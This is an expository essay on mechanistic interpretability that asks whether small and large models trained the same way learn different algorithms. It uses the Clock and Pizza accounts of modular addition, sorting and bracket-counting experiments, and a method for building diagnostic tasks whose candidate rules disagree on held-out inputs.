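# Do small and large models trained the same way learn different algorithms?

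## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set by training on examples. Two networks can learn the same task perfectly but carry it out in different ways. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to sort sixteen whole numbers. Some networks needed both of their attention layers (the parts that carry information from one position in the list to another), while others sorted just as well after the researchers removed the second layer. The network's width, which is how many numbers it uses to represent each item, affected the outcome. Every network that learned the task at a width of 32 relied on both layers, while none did at a width of 80.

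The general question is whether a small model and a large model from the same family, trained on the same task with the same procedure, arrive at the same solution when more than one fits the training data. A model family is a set of networks that share an architecture and differ only in size. A solution is whatever procedure a trained model ends up using on the task.

The most important assumption is that more than one algorithm fits the training data. The examples 0 → 0 and 2 → 4 fit both doubling and squaring, so a model that has learned either rule will score perfectly until it is given a 3. The sorting task is similarly ambiguous. Both solutions sort sixteen numbers, but only the networks that use both layers still sort correctly when the list is much longer. The two models must also share an architecture and training data, because otherwise a difference between them couldn't be attributed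 to size.

### Layers, training and seeds

Most of the experiments that bear on the question use transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, parts of words or single numbers) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token's position. A transformer layer updates all of these vectors once, in two steps. Its attention heads move information between positions: each head computes how much weight one position should give to the others, and adds in a mix of their contents according to those weights. The MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the layer as two additions, leaving out a rescaling step:

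$$h' = h + \text{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h' + \text{MLP}(h')$$

Here $h$ stands for the vectors that enter the layer. Because each step only adds to what is already there, the network still runs if a researcher deletes one of the terms. In ablation, researchers remove or zero part of a trained model to see whether it was needed. The additive structure also explains how a network with two attention layers can end up sorting with one.

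A transformer can grow in two directions. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the number of dimensions or heads in each layer. For a concrete family, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, released language models in eight sizes, which they had trained on the same text in the same order. Five of the sizes show how depth and width vary:

| Parameters | Layers | Dimensions | Heads per layer |
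|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 6 | 512 | 8 |
| 410 million | 24 | 1,024 | 16 |
| 1.0 billion | 16 | 2,048 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 24 | 2,048 | 16 |
| 12 billion | 36 | 5,120 | 40 |

Even here, "larger" is imprecise. The model with 1.0 billion parameters is wider than the one with 410 million but has eight fewer layers. Going from 410 million to 1.4 billion doubles the dimensions and keeps the number of layers and heads the same, so it is nearly a pure comparison of width. However, Biderman and colleagues also lowered the learning rate, the size of each training adjustment, as the models grew.

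The training distribution determines which examples the model is trained on and how often each kind comes up. For the sorting networks, the examples were lists of sixteen different numbers picked at random from a fixed range. The training loss measures how far the model's predictions on the examples are from the right answers, and training repeatedly adjusts the parameters to lower it. The usual loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct token. It is zero when $p = 1$ and grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. Because the loss depends only on outputs, two solutions that produce the same probabilities on the training examples have the same loss, however different their internal steps. The loss by itself therefore cannot determine which of them a training run ends in.

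Chance partly determines which solution a model learns. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, chiefly the starting values of the parameters and the order of the data. Changing the seed barely changes a language model's overall loss. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss of a model with 300 million parameters had a standard deviation of roughly 0.008 across five runs, and the figure stayed close to that when only the starting values or only the data order varied. But a small spread in loss doesn't guarantee that every run learns the same solution. In the sorting experiment, at widths between 32 and 80, some seeds led to one solution and some to the other. We can therefore describe a model size by its solution share, which is the fraction of training runs at that size that end in a given solution.

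### Three claims about larger models

People who call a larger model "better" may have any of three claims in mind.

One difference is that the larger model scores higher, which is the usual finding. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models of five small sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds for each size. Larger models were consistently more accurate on multiple-choice tests, except on harder tests where every size did about as well as guessing.

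Another is that the larger model can do something the smaller one cannot. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of short arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on these problems if they had fewer than 13 billion parameters, while the 13-billion-parameter version did far better.

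The last claim, that the larger model does the same thing by a different method, is the one at issue in the question about solutions.

A new ability does bring a higher score on the task concerned, but a model's score and its method can change independently. A large model might add long numbers by the same column-by-column carrying as a small one and score higher only because it makes fewer mistakes. In the sorting networks, the method changed with size even though accuracy was already perfect at both sizes. The wider networks tended towards the solution that fails on longer lists, so by that measure the change was for the worse.

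Models with equal scores can also behave differently. Van der Wal and colleagues also checked how often models of the same size but different seeds chose the same answers, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Accuracy was much the same across most seeds, yet kappa settled at only about 0.5. A matching score therefore can't be treated as evidence of a matching method. The disagreement doesn't prove that the methods differ either, since two models that guess on the hard questions will also disagree on them.

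Some results don't clearly fit any one claim. Biderman and colleagues found that about 45% of the way through training, Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters or more began to do better on questions whose terms came up more often in the training data. Smaller models largely lacked this correlation. The correlation alone doesn't show whether the larger models had started to answer from memory while the smaller ones did something else, or whether the smaller models were just too inaccurate for any such pattern to appear in their scores.

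A well-known special case of the claim about new abilities is the emergent capability, an ability that smaller models lack and larger models have, and that the smaller models' results did not predict. This definition comes from Wei and colleagues and is the most used in academic work, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). On a graph of performance against scale, performance stays at about the level of guessing until scale passes some threshold, then climbs well above that level. "Scale" can mean the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the amount of computation used in training. Wei and colleagues mostly plot computation. They note that plotting the number of parameters instead gives curves of similar shape, because most model families have increased the two roughly in step.

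The threshold for an ability can differ between model families. On the same arithmetic problems, performance jumped at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and at 68 billion for LaMDA, a Google model. A larger model may also succeed where a smaller one failed. Even at 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. PaLM, a later Google model without the architectural changes they had proposed, beat chance at 540 billion.

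Wei and colleagues define emergence by performance alone. A sudden rise could come from a new method, or from an old one that the larger model carries out well enough for the score to move. (How much of the suddenness comes from the choice of score is a separate dispute.)

### Why researchers need the answer

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a language model's outputs by tracing the computations that produce them. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) reports that the field's detailed work has concentrated on small and mid-sized models and on narrow tasks. Models with more than about 70 billion parameters have too many attention heads to inspect by hand, and each output depends on many heads at once. Researchers therefore study a small model and hope that the large one works the same way. If it doesn't, a correct account of the small model can still be wrong about the large one.

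*Position* (2025) argues that leading AI companies should be required to release small "analog" versions of their models. It gives two reasons for the hope: internal representations grow more alike as models get larger, and capabilities improve smoothly with size. I would expect smooth improvement whether or not small and large models learn the same algorithms, since a score can climb steadily while the mix of methods behind it changes. Similar representations are better evidence, though two models could hold the same information and use it differently.

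In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) points out that the field has no clear principles for deciding when a finding about one model carries over to another. As a test case, he studied a simple component, the attention head that attends to the previous token, in Pythia models of four sizes and several seeds. These heads developed very similarly during training in all the models, though their positions within the network matched less well. The result is encouraging, but such a head is only a building block, and two models could use the same block in different solutions.

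Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong version of the hope. Weak universality means that independently trained models converge on the same algorithms, even if they encode them differently. Strong universality adds that their internal representations converge too. They judge the weak version better supported, citing attention patterns and circuits (small groups of components that together produce a behaviour) that recur across models and scales. Comparing the solutions of a small and a large model from one family tests the weak version directly, under conditions fairly favourable to it, because architecture and data stay the same.

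Recent evidence on transfer is mixed. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026), researchers took directions in one model's vectors that track or control a property, such as whether the model refuses a request, and mapped them into other models. The mapped directions worked about as well as the receiving models' own, across five families and from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, but the experiments did not cover circuits. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared different models on a standard index of similarity between internal activity. They scored 0.875 in the layers before the point of decision and 0.274 after it, which suggests that findings about how models process input will transfer better than findings about how they reason. However, the comparison was across architectures, and similar activity does not prove a shared procedure.

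## When two trained networks count as using different algorithms

Two trained networks can have the same function, the same algorithm or the same weights. The function maps every possible input to an output. The algorithm is the series of intermediate results that leads from input to output. The weights are the parameter values that implement the algorithm. Different algorithms can compute the same function. For example, to multiply 19 by 6, one person might add 60 and 54, while another subtracts 6 from 120. Networks with different weights can also implement the same algorithm.

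Two networks can have different weights and still use the same algorithm, so comparing their weights one by one is not enough to show that their algorithms differ. A neuron, a single unit in an MLP, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Often it then applies ReLU, which passes the total on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes many parameters, but the layer still computes the same sums. Doubling every weight into a ReLU neuron, along with its bias, and halving every weight out of it also leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

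The harder cases are networks whose intermediate results differ although their answers don't.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Modular addition gives the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by $p$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers from 0 to $p-1$. A clock face uses $p = 12$, so eight hours after six o'clock is two o'clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described two procedures that small transformers might use for modular addition. The Clock came from earlier work by Neel Nanda and colleagues, and the Pizza was new.

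Both procedures place each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $ka$, where $k$ is a multiple of $2\pi/p$ called the frequency. If $p = 12$ and $k$ is 30 degrees, the numbers are arranged as on an ordinary clock face. Other multiples of 30 degrees arrange them differently. Both procedures end with a logit for each candidate answer $c$, the raw score that the network later turns into a probability, but they use different steps to get from the circle to the logits.

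The Clock adds the two angles:

1. Represent $a$ as the point $(\cos ka, \sin ka)$ and $b$ as $(\cos kb, \sin kb)$.
2. Multiply coordinates to get the point at the summed angle, using $\cos k(a+b) = \cos ka \cos kb - \sin ka \sin kb$ and $\sin k(a+b) = \sin ka \cos kb + \cos ka \sin kb$.
3. Score each $c$ by how well this point lines up with $(\cos kc, \sin kc)$. The logit is $\cos(k(a+b-c))$.

The right answer gets a logit of 1 for every $a$ and $b$. Step 2 requires multiplication, which attention can do because an attention head multiplies the contents of a position by a weight that depends on the inputs.

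The Pizza never multiplies one input by the other:

1. Represent $a$ and $b$ as the same two points on the circle.
2. Average them. The result is $\cos(k(a-b)/2)$ times the point $(\cos(k(a+b)/2), \sin(k(a+b)/2)).$
3. Double the angle. ReLU neurons can produce absolute values, and $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$.
4. Score each $c$ as in the Clock. The logit is now

$$|\cos(k(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(k(a+b-c)).$$

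Pairs with the same sum have averages that all lie on one line through the centre of the circle. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc, which gives the procedure its name. The extra factor in the logit is the distance of the average from the centre. Take $p = 12$, $k = 30$ degrees and three pairs that all sum to 2:

| Pair | Where the average lies | Pizza logit of 2 | Clock logit of 2 |
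|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | On the rim, at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (8, 6) | Towards 7, 0.87 of the way to the rim | 0.87 | 1 |
| (4, 10) | At the centre | 0 | 1 |

Positions 1 and 7 are opposite each other, at 30 and 210 degrees, and both angles double to 60 degrees, which is the position of 2. The pair (4, 10) is a problem because its average is the centre, and so are the averages of (1, 7) and (2, 8), whose sums are 8 and 10. Every candidate scores 0, so the network has no basis for choosing one.

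Networks get round this by using several frequencies and adding up the logits:

$$\text{logit}(c) = \sum_j |\cos(k_j(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(k_j(a+b-c)).$$

Two numbers that lie nearly opposite each other at one frequency usually don't at another. With $p = 59$, the value in most of these experiments, the Pizza's extra factor for two numbers 29 apart is only 0.03 at the lowest frequency but above 0.99 at double that frequency. Zhong and colleagues tested whether using several frequencies compensates for these small factors by reducing a Pizza-like network's embeddings (the vectors it assigns to the input numbers) to fewer circles. With one circle, the network got 32.8% of answers right and failed completely at certain values of $a-b$. With three, it got 91.4% right.

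The Clock also benefits from extra frequencies, since with a single frequency and $p = 59$, the closest wrong answer scores 0.994, compared with 1 for the right answer. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proved in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the number of frequencies needed for a clear gap grows only with the logarithm of $p$. Their theorem assumes that the logits have the Clock's form and that the frequencies are picked at random. For $p = 59$, it implies that with five frequencies there is at least a 90% chance that the right answer, which scores 5, beats every wrong one by more than 0.5.

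Extra circles of the same kind can't rescue (4, 10) when $p = 12$. If $k$ is an odd multiple of 30 degrees, the extra factor is still 0, and if it is an even multiple, the answers 2 and 8 tie. A different kind of circle does work. Zhong and colleagues found "accompanying pizzas", which place each number at the angle $2ka$ and contribute the logit

$$-\cos(k(a-b))\,\cos(k(a+b-c)).$$

For (4, 10) this gives the right answer a score of 1. Adding it at half strength to the main Pizza changes the three scores in the table from 1, 0.87 and 0 to 0.5, 0.62 and 0.5. The combination depends on $a-b$ almost as little as the Clock does, so the two procedures are harder to tell apart by their outputs.

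### The same procedure in many sets of weights

Training the same network from different random seeds usually produces different frequencies. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, traced this to the random starting weights. Each neuron starts with a little of every frequency. The frequency that is initially strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights grows fastest during training, until it dominates the neuron.

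Networks can follow the same steps while using different frequencies. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds, which also determined the pairs in the training set. All had constant attention: the heads gave each position a fixed weight, so the MLP received the embeddings of $a$ and $b$ only as a sum. Most networks used three to five frequencies, spread roughly evenly across all the possible ones over the full set of networks.

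Yip and colleagues also worked out how the MLP doubles the angle. Each neuron has a phase $\phi$, an offset in its input, and the corresponding offset in its output weights is $2\phi$. If the phases of the neurons at one frequency are spread evenly around the circle, adding up their outputs approximates an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(k(a+b-c)).$$

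Each neuron supplies one rectangle in an approximation of an integral. Two networks can have neurons with different phases and still approximate the same integral. By this account, adding neurons could make the estimate finer without changing the algorithm.

The account fits most of the runs. In 100 of the 151 networks, each neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output, and in another 27, fewer than ten of the 512 neurons broke this pattern. Among the 100, the approximation's error was below 10% for 295 of 358 combinations of network and frequency. The remaining 24 networks departed further from the pattern, so whether networks trained from different seeds share a procedure needs to be checked.

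### What changed with width

Zhong and colleagues wanted to know when a network learns the Clock and when it learns the Pizza. They trained one-layer transformers on 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs for $p = 59$, varying the width from 32 to 512 dimensions and scaling the MLP in proportion. They also varied the attention rate $\alpha$, which blends ordinary attention with constant attention. At $\alpha = 1$ the network is an ordinary transformer, and at $\alpha = 0$ its attention weights don't depend on the input.

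They sorted the results with two measures. Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to a small change in the embedding of $a$ and to the same change in the embedding of $b$:

$$s_g = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{S}\frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{|g_a|\,|g_b|}.$$

Here $g_a$ is the gradient of the logit of $c$ with respect to the embedding of $a$, which measures how strongly the logit responds to each number in that embedding, and $g_b$ is the same for $b$. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, and $S$ is a random set of 100 combinations of $a$, $b$ and $c$. The Pizza algorithm uses only the average of the two embeddings, so the gradients are equal and $s_g$ is 1. In the Clock algorithm, the logit's response to $a$ depends on $b$, so the gradients generally differ.

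Distance irrelevance measures how little the right answer's logit, $L_{a,b}$, depends on the difference between the inputs:

$$q = \frac{\frac{1}{p}\sum_{d}\text{std}_a(L_{a,a+d})}{\text{std}_{a,b}(L_{a,b})}.$$

The numerator is the spread of logits among pairs with the same difference $d$, averaged over all differences, and the denominator is the spread over all pairs. In the Pizza, the difference accounts for most of the spread, so $q$ is low. In a perfect Clock, every right answer has the same logit, so $q$ would be zero divided by zero. Trained Clock-like networks are imperfect, and their logits vary with $a+b$ rather than $d$, so their $q$ is high.

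An example network with constant attention had a symmetricity of 99.37% and a distance irrelevance of 0.17. One with ordinary attention had 33.36% and 0.85. At a width of 128, raising the attention rate changed the learned algorithm from Pizza to Clock across a fairly sharp boundary. Wider networks needed a higher attention rate to become Clocks. At some attention rates, narrow networks tended to be Clocks and wide ones Pizzas, even though both answered every validation question correctly. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention, because an attention weight is still a single number however wide the vectors become.

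Changing the attention rate $\alpha$ changes the architecture, so only comparisons across width at a fixed $\alpha$ stay within one model family. The architecture also partly determines the result at $\alpha = 0$. Constant attention passes on little besides the sum of the embeddings, so the gradients will be nearly symmetric whatever the network learns. The clearest evidence would be a change in algorithm with width at $\alpha = 1$. Zhong and colleagues report one network at this attention rate, 1,024 dimensions wide, that met their definition of a Pizza (symmetricity 0.995, distance irrelevance 0.156). They found it "after several tries", which shows that a wide ordinary transformer can learn a Pizza but not how often this happens.

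The plots also leave out most of the training runs, because Zhong and colleagues kept only networks whose embeddings formed clean circles. Of the successful one-layer runs, 34.31% qualified. The embeddings of the others formed lines or more complicated curves, and nobody has worked out what algorithms those networks use. The boundary therefore describes only the networks with circular embeddings, and the share of all networks that use each algorithm at a given width is unknown. Some networks near the boundary may be hybrids that use the Clock algorithm at one frequency and the Pizza algorithm at another.

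### The case that they are one algorithm

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. They looked at what reaches the first layer of MLP neurons, before ReLU. To a good approximation, each neuron there receives

$$\cos(ka + \phi_L) + \cos(kb + \phi_R),$$

with one phase for each input. They took all the neurons that share a frequency and asked what shape their values trace out over every pair $(a, b)$. If the two phases are equal in each neuron, the shape is a flat disc made of the same points as the Pizza's averages. If the phases are independent, it is a torus, the surface of a ring, which keeps $a$ and $b$ separate. Neurons of this form can't produce the Clock's circle of summed angles.

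Hundreds of trained networks gave discs, whether their attention was constant or ordinary. So did one Clock and one Pizza from Zhong and colleagues' collection, where two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation. The two kinds of attention gave nearly the same Betti numbers, which count the holes in each shape. Their phase distributions were only about 0.02 to 0.03 apart on a standard measure that is zero for identical distributions. By comparison, the distance was 0.26 to 0.29 between two plain MLPs, one given the embeddings added together and the other given them side by side.

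This is good evidence against the Clock as a description of what attention passes to the MLP, but some differences between the networks remain. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also recomputed Zhong and colleagues' two measures, using every combination of $a$, $b$ and $c$ for gradient symmetricity rather than a sample of 100. They conclude that the networks with constant and ordinary attention are very close on all their measures. But in their table, the two groups are 0.775 apart on gradient symmetricity, which they label a very strong difference, and 0.21 apart on distance irrelevance. The groups overlap, so neither measure can classify every network, but overlapping groups can still differ on average.

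They also found a trace of the Clock in the networks with ordinary attention. A few first-layer neurons responded partly to $a+b$ directly, which requires some multiplication. They describe attention as a non-linearity too weak to make all the neurons behave this way.

The two sides use different tests to decide whether networks use the same algorithm. Zhong and colleagues explicitly define a Pizza by its logit pattern rather than the circuit that produces it, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go by the shape of the intermediate results. These tests can disagree about a single network. Yip and colleagues' main network had constant attention, so it could only average, which makes it a Pizza by its internals. But its logits were closer to a Clock's, with the Clock formula fitting them better than the Pizza formula did ($R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.86, where 1 is a perfect fit). The better fit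 came from weaker signals at double the main frequencies, which fill the Pizza's gap in the same way as the accompanying pizzas.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also make the broader but less convincing claim that even the MLP with the torus learns the same solution as the other networks, because all of them map a torus to a circle in different ways. When a network represents the numbers as points on circles, however, the map from torus to circle is modular addition itself. Any network that embeds its inputs this way and gets the answers right must compute that map, so the shared map shows that the networks compute the same function, but not that they use the same algorithm.

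McCracken and colleagues are more careful about the level at which they call the networks the same. In their account, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a band of candidates, and the right answer is where the bands overlap. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which the only positive whole number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 is 10. They call this an abstract algorithm and treat the Clock and the Pizza as two implementations of it, much as a program can search a graph using either of two data structures. On that view both sides can be right, because the networks share a strategy but carry out a step of it differently.

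The evidence seems to me to favour a difference of degree. Networks with either kind of attention start from something close to the average used in the Pizza algorithm, and ordinary attention adds a varying amount of multiplication. The boundaries that Zhong and colleagues drew may then mark where the amount of multiplication passes a threshold, rather than a switch between two complete procedures. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did not test this, since they compared only attention rates of 0 and 1, did not vary the width, and used different training settings.

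### Three grades of difference

Much of this dispute comes from using the word "different" for findings of unequal strength. The strongest finding is that two networks systematically give different answers to some valid inputs, as they would if each followed its own rule. Occasional disagreement isn't enough, because it also occurs when one network carries out the same rule less reliably. The networks that sort sixteen numbers equally well but give different answers on longer lists differ in this sense. Clock and Pizza networks with perfect accuracy can't differ this way, because modular addition with $p = 59$ has only 3,481 possible questions and both kinds answer all of them correctly. A task with more inputs can include diagnostic inputs, on which the candidate rules predict different outputs.

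A difference in logits is weaker because the networks still give the same answers, though their scores vary with the input in different ways. Adding a constant to all the logits for a question changes no probabilities, and multiplying them all by a positive number changes only the confidence, so a fair comparison has to ignore both changes. The Clock and Pizza formulas still differ under such a comparison. This difference can affect accuracy when something damages the network. Cutting the embeddings down to one circle made a Pizza network fail at particular values of $a-b$, while the accuracy of a Clock network did not depend on $a-b$.

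The weakest finding is a difference in internals only, where both the answers and the logits match. The difference may be as trivial as two swapped neurons, which doesn't change the algorithm, or as substantial as one network multiplying where another averages. To claim a different algorithm, a researcher has to name an intermediate result that only one network computes and show that this network relies on it, for example by ablation. Size can change a network's internals without meeting that standard. McCracken and colleagues found that neurons in narrow networks often carried traces of a second frequency, which faded as the networks got wider, but the wider networks still combined frequencies to find the same sum.

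## Building a task whose solutions show in the outputs

Networks that have mastered modular addition never disagree in their answers, so telling their solutions apart means examining logits or internals. To compare many models without taking each one apart, a researcher needs a task in which different solutions lead to different answers. The design has five steps:

1. Write down the candidate rules: procedures, stated exactly, that a model might learn from the training data.
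2. Train only on inputs for which all the candidate rules give the same output.
3. Test on diagnostic inputs, chosen so that every pair of rules disagrees on at least some of them.
4. Assign each trained model to the rule that best predicts its outputs on those inputs.
5. Keep a separate class for models that match none of the rules.

Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, put the core of this in symbols. For two rules $C_1$ and $C_2$, training examples $(x_i, y_i)$ numbered 1 to $n$, and held-out inputs numbered $n+1$ to $k$, the task must satisfy

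$$C_1(x_i) = C_2(x_i) = y_i \ \text{ for all } i \le n, \qquad C_1(x_i) \neq C_2(x_i) \ \text{ for some } i > n.$$

Their example is $f(3) = 6$, which fits doubling, adding three and a constant function. Because the training data do not distinguish between these rules, the one a model learns must come from its inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training procedure to produce some generalizations rather than others. A comparison across sizes tests whether that tendency changes as models get larger.

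*Controversial stimuli* (2019) uses similar logic to compare models of human vision. It proposes showing people images that two models classify differently, so that any response is evidence against at least one model. The response may be evidence against both, which is why the design needs its fifth step.

### A worked example with three bits

Suppose the inputs are strings of three bits and the output is a single bit. Rule A returns the first bit. Rule B returns the majority bit, the one that occurs at least twice. Both rules return 0 for 000, 001 and 010, and 1 for 101, 110 and 111. These six strings are the training set. The rules disagree only on 011 and 100, which are the diagnostic inputs.

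A function that fits the training set can return either bit for each of the two remaining strings, so there are four such functions:

| Function | Output for 011 | Output for 100 | The same function as a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the first bit | 0 | 1 | Only the first bit has a vote |
| B: the majority | 1 | 0 | One vote per bit, two needed to return 1 |
| C: 1 if both A and B return 1 | 0 | 0 | The first bit has two votes, three needed |
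| D: 1 if either A or B returns 1 | 1 | 1 | The first bit has two votes, two needed |

A model could easily learn C or D, even though the researcher named only A and B, because a single neuron can compute any of the four functions. Each one compares a weighted sum of the bits with a threshold, as the last column shows.

To identify the function a model learned, the researcher has to keep its answer to each diagnostic string. A single answer leaves more than one possibility, since a model that returns 0 for 011 could have learned A or C. An average score can't distinguish C from D, because each agrees with the majority rule on one of the two strings. A model that guesses would also agree on one of the two, on average.

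With so few strings, a learner can match rule A perfectly without having any rule about the first bit. For example, it could store the six training strings and classify a new one by a majority vote among the stored strings that differ from it in one bit. For 011, those are 001, 010 and 111, with outputs 0, 0 and 1, so the learner returns 0. For 100 it returns 1. Both outputs match rule A. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021) separates such learners, which generalize by similarity to stored examples, from learners that apply one rule everywhere.

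The imitation becomes visible with strings of five bits. The only training string one bit away from 10000 is 00000, so the learner returns 0, the majority's answer. The training strings one bit away from 11000 are 01000, 11100, 11010 and 11001, so it returns 1, the first bit's answer. Over all ten diagnostic strings, it agrees with the first bit on eight and with the majority on two, so it is classified as matching neither rule.

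Longer strings also allow far more solutions that nobody has named. For an odd length $n = 2m + 1$, the number of strings on which the two rules disagree is

$$d = 2^{2m} - \binom{2m}{m},$$

and $2^d$ functions fit the training set.

| Length | Training strings | Diagnostic strings | Functions that fit the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 22 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 7 | 84 | 44 | About 18 trillion |
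| 9 | 326 | 186 | About $10^{56}$ |

All but two of the functions in each row differ from both A and B. Each diagnostic string a researcher tests halves the number of functions that fit the results, so identifying a single function requires testing every diagnostic string. That is impossible for long inputs, and the realistic aim is to show that a model rarely, if ever, departs from a rule. If a model departs from the rule on 5% of diagnostic inputs, a random sample of ten will include no departures about 60% of the time, and a sample of a hundred will include none less than 1% of the time. Testing more inputs also makes a lucky match less likely. A model that guesses will match rule A on two strings one time in four, but on twenty strings only about one time in a million.

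Adding a candidate rule can leave fewer strings for training. If rule E returns the last bit, rules A, B and E agree on only four of the eight three-bit strings (000, 010, 101 and 111), and sixteen functions now fit the training set. The three rules also can't give three different answers on one string, because there are only two possible outputs. The researcher therefore needs 011 or 100 to separate the first bit from the majority, and 001 or 110 to separate the majority from the last bit.

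### The same design with trained networks

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, applied the design to strings of up to 40 brackets, which their transformers had to label true or false. The counting rule returns true if a string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones. Half of the training strings satisfied both rules, like `(())`, and half satisfied neither, like `((()`.

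The 1,000 diagnostic strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an improper order, such as )(. The counting rule labels all of them true, while the nesting rule labels all of them false. Li and colleagues trained 270 models with one, two or three layers, varying the seed, the number of heads and the weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the parameters during training. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kind used in training.

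Sixty-six models labelled every diagnostic string true, and three labelled every one false. If a model needs only 90% agreement to count as nesting, the nesting class grows from 3 models to 28. The share of models assigned to a solution can therefore depend heavily on the cut-off, which is a reason to choose it before looking at the results.

Depth affected what the models learned. Of the 66 perfect counters, 61 had one layer, none had two and five had three. No one-layer model learned nesting, and two-layer models tended towards nesting more than three-layer models did. Using four heads per layer instead of two made no detectable difference, but this was a weak test of size because the heads split the same 64 dimensions and the number of parameters stayed the same.

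Li and colleagues also found a solution they had not planned for. Eighteen one-layer models labelled a diagnostic string true if it began with an opening bracket and false otherwise. About 55% of the strings began with a closing bracket, so these models scored about 55% by the nesting rule. Some deeper models had the same score at some point during training without following the first symbol, so Li and colleagues could not have identified the group from the score alone. They found it by comparing the models' judgments string by string.

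The bracket task has a weakness, which is that its two rules disagree in only one direction. Every properly nested string has equal counts, so any string that is true under the nesting rule is also true under the counting rule. A model that returned false for anything unfamiliar would therefore be mistaken for one that had learned nesting. The three-bit task avoids this problem because a model that returns 0 for both diagnostic strings has learned C rather than A or B.

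A strict criterion can also leave most models without a label. Kharitonov and Chaabouni measured the fraction of seeds that agreed perfectly with a rule, which is a solution share with the highest possible cut-off. In one task, they trained networks on a single example that mapped ten copies of one symbol to ten copies of another. A network could learn to produce as many symbols as it received or always to produce ten. They ran one recurrent network, an older architecture that reads its input one symbol at a time, 100 times, and no run matched either rule perfectly on other lengths.

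To get a finer measure, they retrained the network as they revealed the held-out answers one at a time, and added up how badly it predicted each answer just before seeing it. Up to a constant, this gives the description length

$$L = -\sum_t \log p_{t-1}(y_t \mid x_t),$$

where $p_{t-1}$ is the probability from the network trained on everything before example $t$. They computed $L$ once with the answers from each rule. The rule with the smaller $L$ is the one the network picks up more readily. In the example above, $L$ was 49 for the fixed output and 88 for copying the length, a clear preference that the count of perfect matches had missed. Kharitonov and Chaabouni also varied the size of their networks and found that size sometimes changed the strength of a preference but rarely reversed it (in 3 of 136 settings). A comparison that records only the winning rule would overlook such changes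 in strength.

Some models may also combine rules. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, which are tables of probabilities for the next symbol given the current one. They described four prediction rules. Each rule counts either single symbols or pairs of adjacent symbols in the sequence, then uses those counts either to find the training chains that fit best or to estimate the next symbol from the sequence alone.

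Because each rule gives exact probabilities, Park and colleagues could compare it with a model's full prediction rather than only its top choice. Shuffling the sequence separated the two statistics because it changes which symbols follow which but not how often each occurs. Testing on sequences from new chains separated retrieving training chains from estimation. A weighted mixture of the four rules reproduced the models' predictions almost exactly, with weights that depended on the amount of training, the number of chains and the length of the sequence. Model size shifted the points at which one rule overtook another. Assigning each model to a single rule would have hidden these mixtures. The task follows the second step of the design only loosely, because the rules do not predict the training sequences equally well.

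### Ambiguous tasks and tasks with a settled function

The bit and bracket tasks are ambiguous because their training data fit more than one function. The same is true of English question formation and in-context regression, two tasks that researchers have used to study depth. The candidate functions for each task give different outputs on some inputs, so a model's answers to those inputs can distinguish between them.

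In other tasks, each input has one correct answer, but several algorithms can compute it. Every correct algorithm for sorting a list, adding modulo 59 or tracking a series of permutations gives the same answers, so a test that uses only answers cannot identify which one a model learned.

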